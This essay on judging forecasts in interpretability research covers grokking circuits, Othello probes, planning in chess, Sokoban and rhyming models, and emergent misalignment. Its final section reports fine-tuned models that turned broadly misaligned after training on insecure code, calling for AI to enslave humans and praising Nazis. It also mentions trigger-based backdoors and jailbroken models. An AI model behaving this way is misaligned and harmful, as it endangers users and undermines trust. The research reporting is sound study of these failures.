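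The number of questions needed to show that a forecaster beats the 50% baseline also depends on how confident their forecasts are. Someone who always gives their preferred answer 70% gets a better Brier score than the baseline only if they are right more than 60% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, it takes about 180 questions to show that their rate is above 60%. Someone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time, but if they are right 90% of the time, about 35 questions are enough to show this.

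All of these figures assume that the questions are independent. Twenty people's answers to one question are scored against the same result, so they don't count as twenty tests. Questions about the same network are also linked. If the maze network had turned out to have a single objective, forecasts about its sub-policies, its goals and the separate effects of the two vectors would probably all have failed.

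If ρ is the correlation between results on the same network, m questions about it are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.2. Then twenty questions about one network are worth 4.2 independent questions, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than five. To get the equivalent of 137 independent questions, researchers would need 658 questions if they asked twenty about each of 33 networks, or 247 if they asked five about each of 50.

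No ordinary project studies 33 networks in depth, so teams would have to pool their questions and use the same form and scoring rules. The networks should also differ from one another. Turner could have split his single forecast about the fourteen other maze networks into fourteen forecasts, but this would have added little evidence about his judgement because the networks had the same layout and learned almost the same task.

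Training fresh networks can take little compute. Li and Sreedhar trained 18 extra copies of their small models in about eight hours on one graphics processor. When they published, they had not looked at any of the copies and had registered two predictions about them, to be scored exactly once. Other people could have added their own forecasts then, with no risk that anyone had already seen the answer.

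### What surprise is worth

How much a result surprises forecasters is a poor measure of its value. Suppose a company plans to use a probe as an alarm for deception, and forecasters give a 90% chance that it will work on a new kind of lie. The test is still worth running, because a failure would change what the company does. But a question that splits forecasters evenly, such as which of two layers represents the days of the week, may not affect any decision. Vivalt makes a similar point in Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, where she suggests concentrating on studies with the most uncertainty or with results most likely to change a policy.

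A surprising result is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose forecasters give an effect a 5% chance of being real, and the experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and falsely reports an absent one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds the effect, the chance that it is real is only 46%. Finding it again in an independent test with the same error rates would raise this to 93%.

One surprising result in Zhu's study held up under such a check. Zhu had given a 60% chance that plain prompts would generate more interference between the merged skills, layer by layer, than prompts wrapped in an instruction template. Instead, the wrapped prompts generated more interference in all three training runs, and did so again in all three runs when Zhu repeated the measurement in a model from a different family.

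## Judging past foresight: networks trained on arithmetic and board games

Most claims to have foreseen a mechanism are about results from before anyone kept records of forecasts, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Four questions help to judge these claims.

1. Was the prediction dated before the result? A forum post or a preprint counts, and so does a sealed file. A memory doesn't, for the reasons Fischhoff found.
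2. Was it specific? It should name a type of network and something to measure in it.
3. What rival did it exclude? A prediction that would have survived the opposite result deserves no credit.
4. Who resolved it? The best judge is someone other than the forecaster, using a rule that a third person could apply.

An account that fails on the first question may still be a good explanation, but it isn't evidence that its author can predict what the next network will learn. Small networks trained on arithmetic suit this test because the mathematics of the task is fully known, and several teams have studied the same kinds of network and reached different conclusions.

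### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a dial with 12 numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do this with 113 numbers, using 30% of the possible sums. The network soon memorised these sums but needed about 10,000 passes through them to get the others right. Researchers call this delay grokking.

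The clock also shows how the network adds. The hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between the total and that answer's position. The right answer is 0° away and scores 1, the maximum. The answer 2 is 30° away and scores 0.87. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998.

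The network therefore uses several circles at once. Suppose the hours on a second circle are 150° apart. Then 10 is at 60°, 3 is at 90° and 1 is at 150°, so 1 again gets the full score, but 2 is at 300° and gets −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer 2 points and any other answer at most 1. Each spacing corresponds to a frequency, and the network used five of the 56 available. Cosines at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing the five reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

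Nanda and colleagues called the periodic patterns surprising and did not claim to have expected them. A mathematician might consider sines and cosines the obvious tool for anything that wraps around, but could not have predicted from that alone how the network would combine them, since there turned out to be more than one way to do so.

To add two angles x and y, a network needs products, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A transformer can get products from attention, which sets how much weight each input gets. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues held these weights constant and trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59. The networks still placed the numbers on circles, but averaged the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles.

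On a 12-hour dial, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°. So do the halfway points of 11 and 2, of 12 and 1, and of every other pair that adds up to 1 on the dial. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the point is on. The method fails for opposite hours, because their halfway point is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8 but the same halfway point.

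If a network uses the Pizza, its score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are, whereas distance shouldn't matter under the Clock, the algorithm Nanda and colleagues described. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms.

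Many of their networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles by the team's strict criterion, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Someone who had read Nanda and colleagues and predicted circles for a one-layer transformer in this collection would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

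Even the distinction between Clock and Pizza is in dispute. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one Clock network and one Pizza network, both downloaded from those Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together, using their values before negatives are set to zero. In both networks, these values formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza implies. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

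Someone who predicted that a network with ordinary attention would learn the Clock would have been judged right in 2023 and wrong in 2025, though the network had not changed. The two judgments partly concern different parts of the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined what enters the first layer of neurons, whereas the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported was about the final scores. A forecasting question would have had to specify which of these counts.

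### Explanations that came afterwards

In November 2023, ten months after the first result, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues derived the circles from a general principle in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. Training with a very slight penalty on large weights should favour the network with the widest margin. The margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the input where this gap is smallest. Scaling up all the weights can widen the gap in any network of the kind they studied, so they compared networks with the same total weight size.

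"Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization" proves what the maximum-margin network looks like for modular addition if it has one hidden layer with enough neurons, each of which squares its input. Every neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron. Trained networks of this kind matched the theorem. The paper also constructs networks that add correctly without this structure, and these have smaller margins, so the theorem rules out a real alternative.

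Morwani and colleagues set out to explain a finding they describe as unexpected, so their theorem doesn't count as foresight about circles. It could have been tested as a forecast on other designs, with mixed results. For the transformer with 113 numbers, it would have correctly predicted that most neurons use a single frequency, but it would have predicted 56 frequencies across the network, which used five.

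McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to give a single description of all these findings. They report that they began with a different hypothesis, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour dial, this theorem lets one add using only the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. For 10 + 9, the remainders after dividing by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders after dividing by 4 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The only hour with remainders 1 and 3 is 7, the right answer.

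McCracken and colleagues expected networks to do this whenever the size of the dial could be split into factors. Early results seemed to fit, because the networks preferred frequencies that divide the dial evenly. But often a network learned only one such frequency, alongside others that matched no exact remainder, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. In the team's revised, looser version, each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on its own circle, a group they call an approximate coset, and the network finds the answer where many such groups overlap. Clock and Pizza both count as ways of doing this.

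Printing a failed hypothesis is good practice and rare, though without a date or a probability nobody can score it. The looser version is harder to refute. It does make one sharp prediction, about the number of frequencies. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random for a dial of n numbers. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δ × m points if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

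For a 90% chance and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for 113 numbers and eight for 1,130. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, far more slowly than the margin theorem's n/2. When the team trained networks with very different values of n, logarithmic curves fitted the frequency counts well.

This prediction would do well on the second and third questions of the test. It does less well on the first and fourth, because the same people published the formula and the measurements together. They also found that a one-layer network uses about n/2 frequencies, but that adding either a second layer or a trainable table of input values reduces this to a handful. They say they don't know why, so predicting the number of frequencies for a new design still takes some guesswork.

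### Combining reorderings

There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a collection with this property, plus a way to undo each step, a group. Clock arithmetic is another example. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine two members of a group, and proposed a single algorithm that networks could use for any finite group.

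The algorithm relies on representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each reordering, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. Irreducible representations can't be split into smaller ones. For clock arithmetic, they are essentially the rotations at each frequency, so adding on a circle is a special case of the algorithm.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and scores the candidate by the sum along the diagonal of the product. The right candidate gets the largest possible score because its product is the identity matrix.

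Ten months later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described a different mechanism in the same kind of network trained on the same task. The paper reported neurons that each detect one simple fact, such as whether the combined reordering moves the fifth object to first place. The reorderings that do this form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which the group divides.

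Such a neuron adds two numbers. The first depends on where the first reordering puts the fifth object, and rises in steps of 2 from −4 for first place to 4 for fifth. The second depends on which place the second reordering moves to the front, and falls in steps of 2 from 4 for first place to −4 for fifth. The numbers add to zero if and only if the two places match, which is when the fifth object ends up in front. There are 25 questions about whether a given object ends up in a given place, and their answers identify the combined reordering.

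Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then argued that both teams were partly right. In their account, each neuron uses a single irreducible representation and has a constant value on each coset. Together, these properties mean that the matrices rearrange a small set of points. For the most common larger representation, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The table gives the three accounts' main predictions for networks that combine reorderings of five objects.

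| Account | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | The scores are a sum of a few known patterns, one for each representation in use. | Two patterns explained 85% of the variation in the scores. |
| Chughtai and colleagues | The neurons contain the matrix of the combined reordering. | It explained 11% of the variation in the main group of neurons, but removing it made the network worse than guessing. |
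| Stander and colleagues | Each neuron's inputs hardly vary within a coset. | This was true of the vast majority of neurons in 128 networks. |
| Stander and colleagues | Only cancelling matters, so neurons could ignore the sign of their input. | With this change, accuracy was 100% and the average error fell about five-million-fold. |
| Wu and colleagues | The account is complete enough to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. | It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. |

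Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for trivial one-by-one matrices. They argue that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset explanation equally well. Their best evidence seemed to be that the network improved when they made its neurons ignore signs, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. But Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right and got results in the same direction, so the interventions are weaker evidence for cosets than they seemed.

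Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. This minimum drops sharply if the explanation leaves out something important. With the coset explanation, it was 0% for every network. With their own explanation, it was close to 100% for about half of the networks, and calculating it took a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 input pairs. For most of the rest, it was 0%. They found that many of these remaining networks did not work the way their explanation described, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks.

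A program like this is a good way to resolve a forecast because its result doesn't depend on which theory anyone prefers. It can still be unfair to a theory, because a person has to translate the theory into code, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of the assumptions they made in doing this for the coset account may have been too pessimistic.

Two of the three papers contain some evidence of prediction. Chughtai and colleagues thank Sam Marks for the core idea of the algorithm and trace the project to a conversation at a party, so the idea may well have come before the measurements. Wu and colleagues credit their co-author Jacob Drori with predicting parts of the structure during the project. Stander and colleagues, however, say the circuits surprised them. Marks and Drori may have shown foresight, but readers can't tell what alternatives they considered or how confident they were.

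The clearest prior expectation in these papers turned out to be wrong. Chughtai and colleagues "naively" thought that networks would prefer representations with small matrices, and for five objects they expected nothing larger than four by four. In 50 training runs, the networks commonly learned five-by-five representations too. They also learned one four-by-four representation much more often than the other, although the rarer one performs better for the same total weight size, so a forecaster relying on that measure would probably have picked the wrong one.

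Wu and colleagues later proposed a reason why networks learn one representation more often than the other. The common representation has five points and needs at least 25 neurons to handle them, while the rare one has ten points and needs 100. Ranking the representations from fewest to most points also matches the earlier team's ranking from most to least common. This is a better explanation than matrix size, but Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies when they proposed it. A fair test would be to rank the representations of a group nobody has tried before training networks on it.

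### What the 2026 results did to the older claims

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved part of the 2023 picture for every finite group. Their network has one hidden layer and neurons that square their input, and its training data includes every pair of group elements. When training starts from random weights, with probability one each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where that differs). They also proved that the neuron uses only the simplest possible part of that representation's matrices, which agrees with the form Wu and colleagues had found.

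Cosets don't appear in the theorem, so it leaves open a conjecture that McCracken and colleagues published in 2025. They predicted that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. The prediction is on record, and it covers many groups that nobody has examined. But their definition for clock arithmetic sets no useful limit on the size of an approximate coset, which may include every number on the dial. Before anyone could score the conjecture, someone would have to add a limit and extend the definition to other groups.

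The best example of foresight in this literature dates from February 2023, when Chughtai and colleagues suggested, in a remark about future work, that the random starting weights might already contain "lottery tickets", small advantages that would let researchers anticipate what a network will learn before training it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) showed how the starting weights determine which frequencies a two-layer network adopts. Later, He and colleagues proved a similar result for all groups in which elements can be combined in any order without changing the result. In each neuron, the representation that is strongest at the start almost always wins, and the others shrink exponentially.

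The remark came years before other people's results settled the question, and it ruled out a real possibility, that chance events during training decide what a network learns. Its weakness is that it said "may", so it would not have been wrong even if the results had gone the other way. With these results, a forecaster could now do better by inspecting a network's starting weights, writing down a predicted frequency for each of several hundred neurons, and then training the network. Because the theorems cover simplified networks, the interesting test would be on an ordinary transformer.

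The 2023 algorithm also implied that a network should learn multiplication modulo a prime by the same method as addition, because the nonzero numbers form a group under multiplication. Earlier studies seemed to contradict this because they found all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that result to the researchers having arranged the numbers in the wrong order.

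The prime 7 gives a simple example of the right order. Successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, multiplying two of them means adding their positions, starting again at 1 after position 6. For example, 2 and 6 are in the second and third positions, so their product is in the fifth, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the study analysed the network in this order, only a few frequencies remained. Anyone who had judged the implication on the earlier evidence would probably have judged it incorrect, because that evidence came from an analysis suited to a different task.

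### Othello: "black" and "white", or "mine" and "yours"

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language-model-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong about more than 20% of the squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong about fewer than 2%. When Li and colleagues used these probes to edit the board in the network's activations, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. They concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear way.

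In March 2023 Neel Nanda showed that linear probes were right about more than 99% of squares in the later layers if they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The network predicts the moves of both players, and the next move depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

The first probes failed because a disc's color depends on the product of two features. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers can reproduce their product, so a linear probe can read each of them and still be unable to tell black from white.

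The general part of this result had already been published as a hypothesis. In September 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in their activations, which is what a linear probe detects. The hypothesis ruled out a serious alternative, and Li and colleagues' result at first looked like a counterexample. The check on it was also fairly independent, since anyone can train the probes. Later in 2023, Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, wrote a paper about the linear representation with Nanda and Andrew Lee.

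However, the hypothesis did not predict "mine" and "yours", because it specifies only that features are linear, not which features a network will have. A supporter can therefore respond to any failed probe by suggesting that the network represents some other quantity. To make the hypothesis falsifiable, a forecaster would have to list the candidate quantities before probing and accept that the hypothesis is wrong if linear probes failed on all of them.

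### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Chess programs traditionally search by trying out moves, replies and further moves, and comparing the results. Leela Chess Zero combines such a search with a neural network that suggests moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network itself also looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single pass, or relies on a large collection of rules of thumb about what good moves look like.

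They used puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In each puzzle the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. Patching the activations on the square where that second move lands disrupted the network's choice of first move unusually strongly. The team also found attention heads that carry information between the squares of present and future moves. A simple probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network rated one line clearly best. In 2025 Diogo Cruz extended the work and reported that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines.

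In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network (one that reuses its layers and keeps a memory from step to step) to play it. The network behaved as if it planned, solving more levels when it had extra steps to compute before its first move. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network in 2024 and noticed that it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Giving it time to compute first removed much of this circling.

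In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read the directions in which the network would later move and push boxes. They found that plans formed forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed the network's behaviour by editing those plans. Taufeeque and colleagues, also in 2025, traced part of the mechanism, in which certain channels hold a planned direction for each square and small filters extend these paths one square at a time. When two paths compete, the stronger activation tends to survive, a little like a search keeping the better-scoring option. Unlike a textbook search, the network handles each box separately and has no single representation of the whole position.

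The best-known expectation on record dates from 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues suggested that trained networks may contain a search. Their suggestion was early, and it excluded networks that rely only on rules of thumb, but they didn't specify which networks would learn to search or how often. The later teams also chose promising cases. Leela's network learns partly by imitating the results of an explicit search, and the Sokoban network had shown signs of planning since 2019, so by 2024 there was little risk in predicting that it contained some kind of plan.

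The verdict also depends on what counts as search. A judge who accepts any representation of future moves that affects the present move would say that both networks search, while one who requires the network to compare whole positions by a single objective, as in the learned-optimiser argument, could reasonably say that neither does. A question written in 2023 about the chess network could have avoided the word "search" by asking whether, averaged over an agreed set of puzzles, patching the landing square of the player's second move would lower the probability of the correct first move more than patching any other square.

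## Judging past foresight: planning and fine-tuning in language models

Two discoveries about language models in early 2025 surprised researchers, and there is some record of what people had expected in each case. In February, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis. In March, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that a Claude model chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Unlike the second result, the first is a behaviour rather than a mechanism, and the evidence of what people expected differs between the two.

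### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could therefore improvise most of a rhyming couplet's second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan by choosing the rhyme first and writing a line that leads up to it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team "set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected to find a circuit with two parallel paths, one to ensure that the last word made sense and the other to ensure that it rhymed. This expectation was specific and had a clear alternative, but the team published no probability for it. A team member later said in an online discussion that they had considered several hypotheses, and that planning had not obviously been the best. This suggests that the team was less surprised than the announcement implies.

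To look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team trained a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of parts of the model using a very large set of units called features. Most features are off at any moment, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as rabbits. The team then traced which features influenced which others. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

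The team then edited these features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. (One of the published successes ends with "a timid hare", so the team may not have required an exact match.) They also tried the edit at other positions in the carrot poem, but it changed the last word only when they made it at the line break.

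The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

The team described its expectation from memory, after seeing the result. Because of hindsight bias, an admission of surprise is more credible than a claim of foresight. But surprise also makes a finding more newsworthy, and a team has less reason to mention an expectation that came true. Without a probability recorded beforehand, nobody can tell whether the team had given planning a 5% or a 40% chance.

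*Anticipation in LLMs*, an essay that was online before Anthropic's result, came closer to predicting it. The essay argued from finished poems that language models anticipate their rhymes. In one poem, the model rhymed "true" with "you" and put "with" before it. Most other rhymes for "true", such as "queue" or "stew", would sound odd after "with". The essay conceded that there were other explanations. It deserves credit for expecting some anticipation, but readers can't tell from a finished poem whether the model settled on "you" before the line began or only a word or two before writing it.

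### Do other models plan their rhymes?

The first attempts to find rhyme planning in other models suggested that Claude might be unusual. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It produced a rhyming line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no evidence that it had planned the rhyme.

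*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a larger study, divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

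The simplest planning task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often wrote "a", but they also had features for the coming word. Amplifying these features fivefold made the models much more likely to write "an". Someone could therefore have correctly predicted that the mid-sized models would fail and still been wrong about whether they contained the beginnings of a plan.

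On couplets, the larger models used a circuit that looks a lot like improvisation. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line activate and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line. Other features there represent its sound, which the model uses to pick a rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen edited these sound features to represent a different rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forwards but show no strong backward planning.

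Anthropic's team had expected something similar in the Claude model it studied. That expectation was wrong, but it would have been roughly right for Qwen-3, so a single failed forecast is weak evidence of how well the team understood language models in general.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the Plan?* that implicit planning is universal, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. They found it in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. They added a steering vector for a new rhyme at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, whichever worked better. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme, except for a few that rhyme poorly anyway. Steering could also change the middle of the second line, as when one model's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed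 in a golden light".

In its funding proposal on the website Manifund, this team said it aimed to provide evidence that language models plan implicitly in poetry. But the team also mentioned earlier research in which steering vectors had worked on rhymes, so it was partly predicting a result it had already seen.

The disagreement is mainly about what counts as a plan. Steering the last word of the first line may only change the sound that the model attends to later, so an improvising model would also produce the new rhyme. An edit at the line break is a better test of planning, because an improvising model can get the sound from the rhyme word itself without using the line break.

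Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the line break directly in three families of models. Their probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But patching activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In its earlier layers, the activations at the rhyme word determined the next rhyme, and from about layer 30 the activations at the line break did.

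*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) treated Anthropic's result as a prediction about other models and divided it into three claims: the edit should work at only one position, that position should be the line break, and features for the planned word should be active there. Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The first claim held. Of 444 combinations of a poem and a new rhyme, 247 showed a clear effect, and in all of them the edit worked best at the last token before the rhyme.

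The other two claims failed. When Jacopin edited features at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the added word usually appeared immediately. In one set of tests, it was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. The edit used features that make a model write a particular word, so it could have missed features that only represent a plan. To address this, Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for another rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin describes the findings as a limit on where Anthropic's result applies rather than a refutation, which is fair because the tested models are far smaller than Claude.

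Suppose someone had forecast in 2024 that a language model with 2 billion parameters would plan its rhymes. A judge would probably call the forecast correct if they accepted steering at the last word as evidence, but would call it wrong if they required an effect at the line break. The forecast would have needed to specify the position of the edit, just as the question about the chess network has to specify the square.

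### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task, was discovered by accident. For an earlier project, Betley and colleagues had trained models to write insecure code and tested whether the models could describe what they had learned. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the result, quotes Betley recalling that these models also rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values. The researchers decided to check whether this was true.

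In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for help with code and receives an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. After training on these examples, GPT-4o sometimes responded to questions unrelated to code by claiming that AI should enslave humans, giving dangerous advice to a user who was only bored, or picking leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests.

Betley and colleagues varied the training set to find out what caused this. The effect disappeared when they trained the model on secure code. It mostly disappeared when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a security class. Training on number sequences with bad associations, such as 666, also caused some misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

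The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the eight questions in the paper's main figure, and 5.7% of the time on 48 other questions, which the team had fixed in advance. Most of the other models in the original study gave misaligned answers to those 48 questions about 3% of the time or less.

### What the survey asked

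Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers who did not know the results. Evans described the survey in the thread announcing the paper, which Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quoted on 26 February. The researchers read a long list of possible experimental outcomes, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Evans reports that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

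In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Evans called it "a little survey" and repeated that people had not expected the result. Neither account specifies how many people answered, who they were, which other outcomes were on the list or what ratings people gave. Both are first-hand summaries by someone with a stake in the finding, and readers can't check them.

The design was better than the maze questionnaire's in one respect, because the invented outcomes hid which results were real. But a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. A detailed outcome also tends to look unlikely whatever the forecaster believes about language models, and "the model praises Hitler" is much more specific than "the model gives some harmful answers outside coding". The ratings of the invented outcomes would help to check for this effect, because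 if researchers found those just as surprising, the survey shows only that they considered every dramatic result unlikely.

Even so, the survey is better evidence than the reactions that followed publication. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes several people who said the result was obvious, and argues that most of them were misremembering what they had thought. Colin Fraser said he had predicted it and was still surprised. According to the commentary, he had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. This was correct, but many other outcomes would have fit the prediction equally well. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the outcome. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

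### Two referees

*Nature* published the research in 2026. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the first referee also found the step from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising", because the two seem so different.

The second referee's first report described the finding as "an unexpected generalisation effect" and asked for an explanation. In the next report, the referee objected that the result was not surprising, citing a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues. That paper found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request, so the referee reasoned that a narrow training set could switch off refusal everywhere.

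This may be a small case of hindsight bias, though "unexpected" in the first report could have meant only that the people who trained the model did not intend the effect. The Arditi paper is still a reasonable candidate for foresight, because it has a date and makes a specific claim about a mechanism. But it predicts that a model that has stopped refusing will help a user who asks for something harmful. That doesn't imply that the model will give harmful answers to harmless questions, as Betley and colleagues pointed out in their reply. They added that their models behaved very differently from "jailbroken" ones, which researchers had trained to accept harmful requests.

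The comparison is less clear on the preregistered questions. A critic in an online discussion said that the jailbroken GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 5.2% of the time, almost the same as the 5.7% for the model trained on insecure code. If the critic's figures are right, the evidence that the two models differ has to come from other tests.

Both referees had also read the results before judging how surprising they were. Journals could easily get better evidence by sending referees the method first and asking them to predict the results before sending the rest of the paper.

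### How big was the effect?

The critic mainly objected that the most striking numbers depended on how the researchers chose the questions. When another team repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen-2.5, only about 6% of its answers were misaligned. That team then got rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The critic replied that these training sets are much closer to the test questions than code is, since both involve a person asking what to do. On this view, the later work shows that misalignment spreads easily from one kind of advice to another, but with difficulty from code to conversation.

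A member of the other team replied that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to advising someone to murder their husband is a considerable leap, even if both are advice. Betley and colleagues told the *Nature* referees that they aimed to show that the phenomenon exists, and that its exact size varies with the model and the questions. They also pointed to newer results, including a follow-up in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on insecure code.

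Measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend on how researchers count misaligned answers. The original team had GPT-4o grade each answer, and most later teams did the same. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, students fine-tuned a small model on several ordinary datasets and found that a grader using the standard instructions labelled some of the results as emergent misalignment. Many of these answers had simpler explanations. A model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and one trained on database queries replied to ordinary questions with queries. When the students told the grader what the training set contained and asked it to look only for a general change in personality, it labelled a smaller share of answers as misaligned.

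Betley responded that asking whether emergent misalignment occurs is different from asking how strong it is. A few clearly malicious answers are enough to show that it occurs, and it matters little whether the rate is 5% or 15%. But to compare its strength across models, the grading has to exclude answers that merely imitate the training set.

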